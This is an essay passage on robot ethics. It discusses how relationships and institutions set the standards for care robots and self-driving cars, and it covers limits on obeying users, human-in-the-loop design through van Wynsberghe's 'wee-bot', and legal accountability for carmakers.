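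The same relationship can also call for different conduct in different institutions. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would give an older person more freedom to define good care in her own home than in a nursing home, where staff with different responsibilities follow complex rules. For example, a woman who wants her robot to lift her out of bed at three every morning can reasonably insist on it at home, but in a shared nursing home room the robot would wake her neighbour.

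The sector therefore helps set the standard, but it doesn't fully explain the standard's content. A hospital asks for consent because treatment happens to the patient's body, and the same reason would apply if the treatment took place in a car. Institutions can also get things wrong. Tronto, quoted by van Wynsberghe, warns that an institution that assumes people's needs are fixed will probably do harm in trying to meet them.

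Relationships therefore explain most of the difference, and institutions turn it into rules and enforce them. "Domain" is shorthand for both when they match, as they do for a taxi or a robot that reminds a patient to take her tablets. It is a poor guide for a machine whose role is unusual in its sector, such as the delivery robot or the robot that allocates beds.

### What every case requires

All these machines should protect people from serious harm. A competent person may accept some risks for herself, but there are limits to what a machine should do on her orders. Accepting her refusal to take a tablet is different from carrying out an act that would kill her. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss a competent older person who tells a lifting robot to release her over the side of a high balcony. They suggest that we may not want the robot to obey, and note that a human helper who respected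 her autonomy would face the same limit. Much the same standard would apply to a car whose passenger ordered it to drive into a wall.

Someone must also be answerable for what the machine does, and designers can build this in. Van Wynsberghe's proposed "wee-bot" collects urine samples from children having chemotherapy, so that nurses avoid contact with toxic drug residues. It travels to the child's room by itself but waits for a nurse to confirm that she is there. It then takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, returns to the nurse and confirms again that she is there. She decides whether to send it to the laboratory or let it do the analysis, and she remains responsible for getting the results to the cancer specialist.

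A car in traffic can't wait for a person to approve each manoeuvre, the way a healthcare robot can wait for a nurse, so responsibility has to work differently. The company responsible for the car under British law can investigate a bad manoeuvre and change the software in every car that might repeat it.
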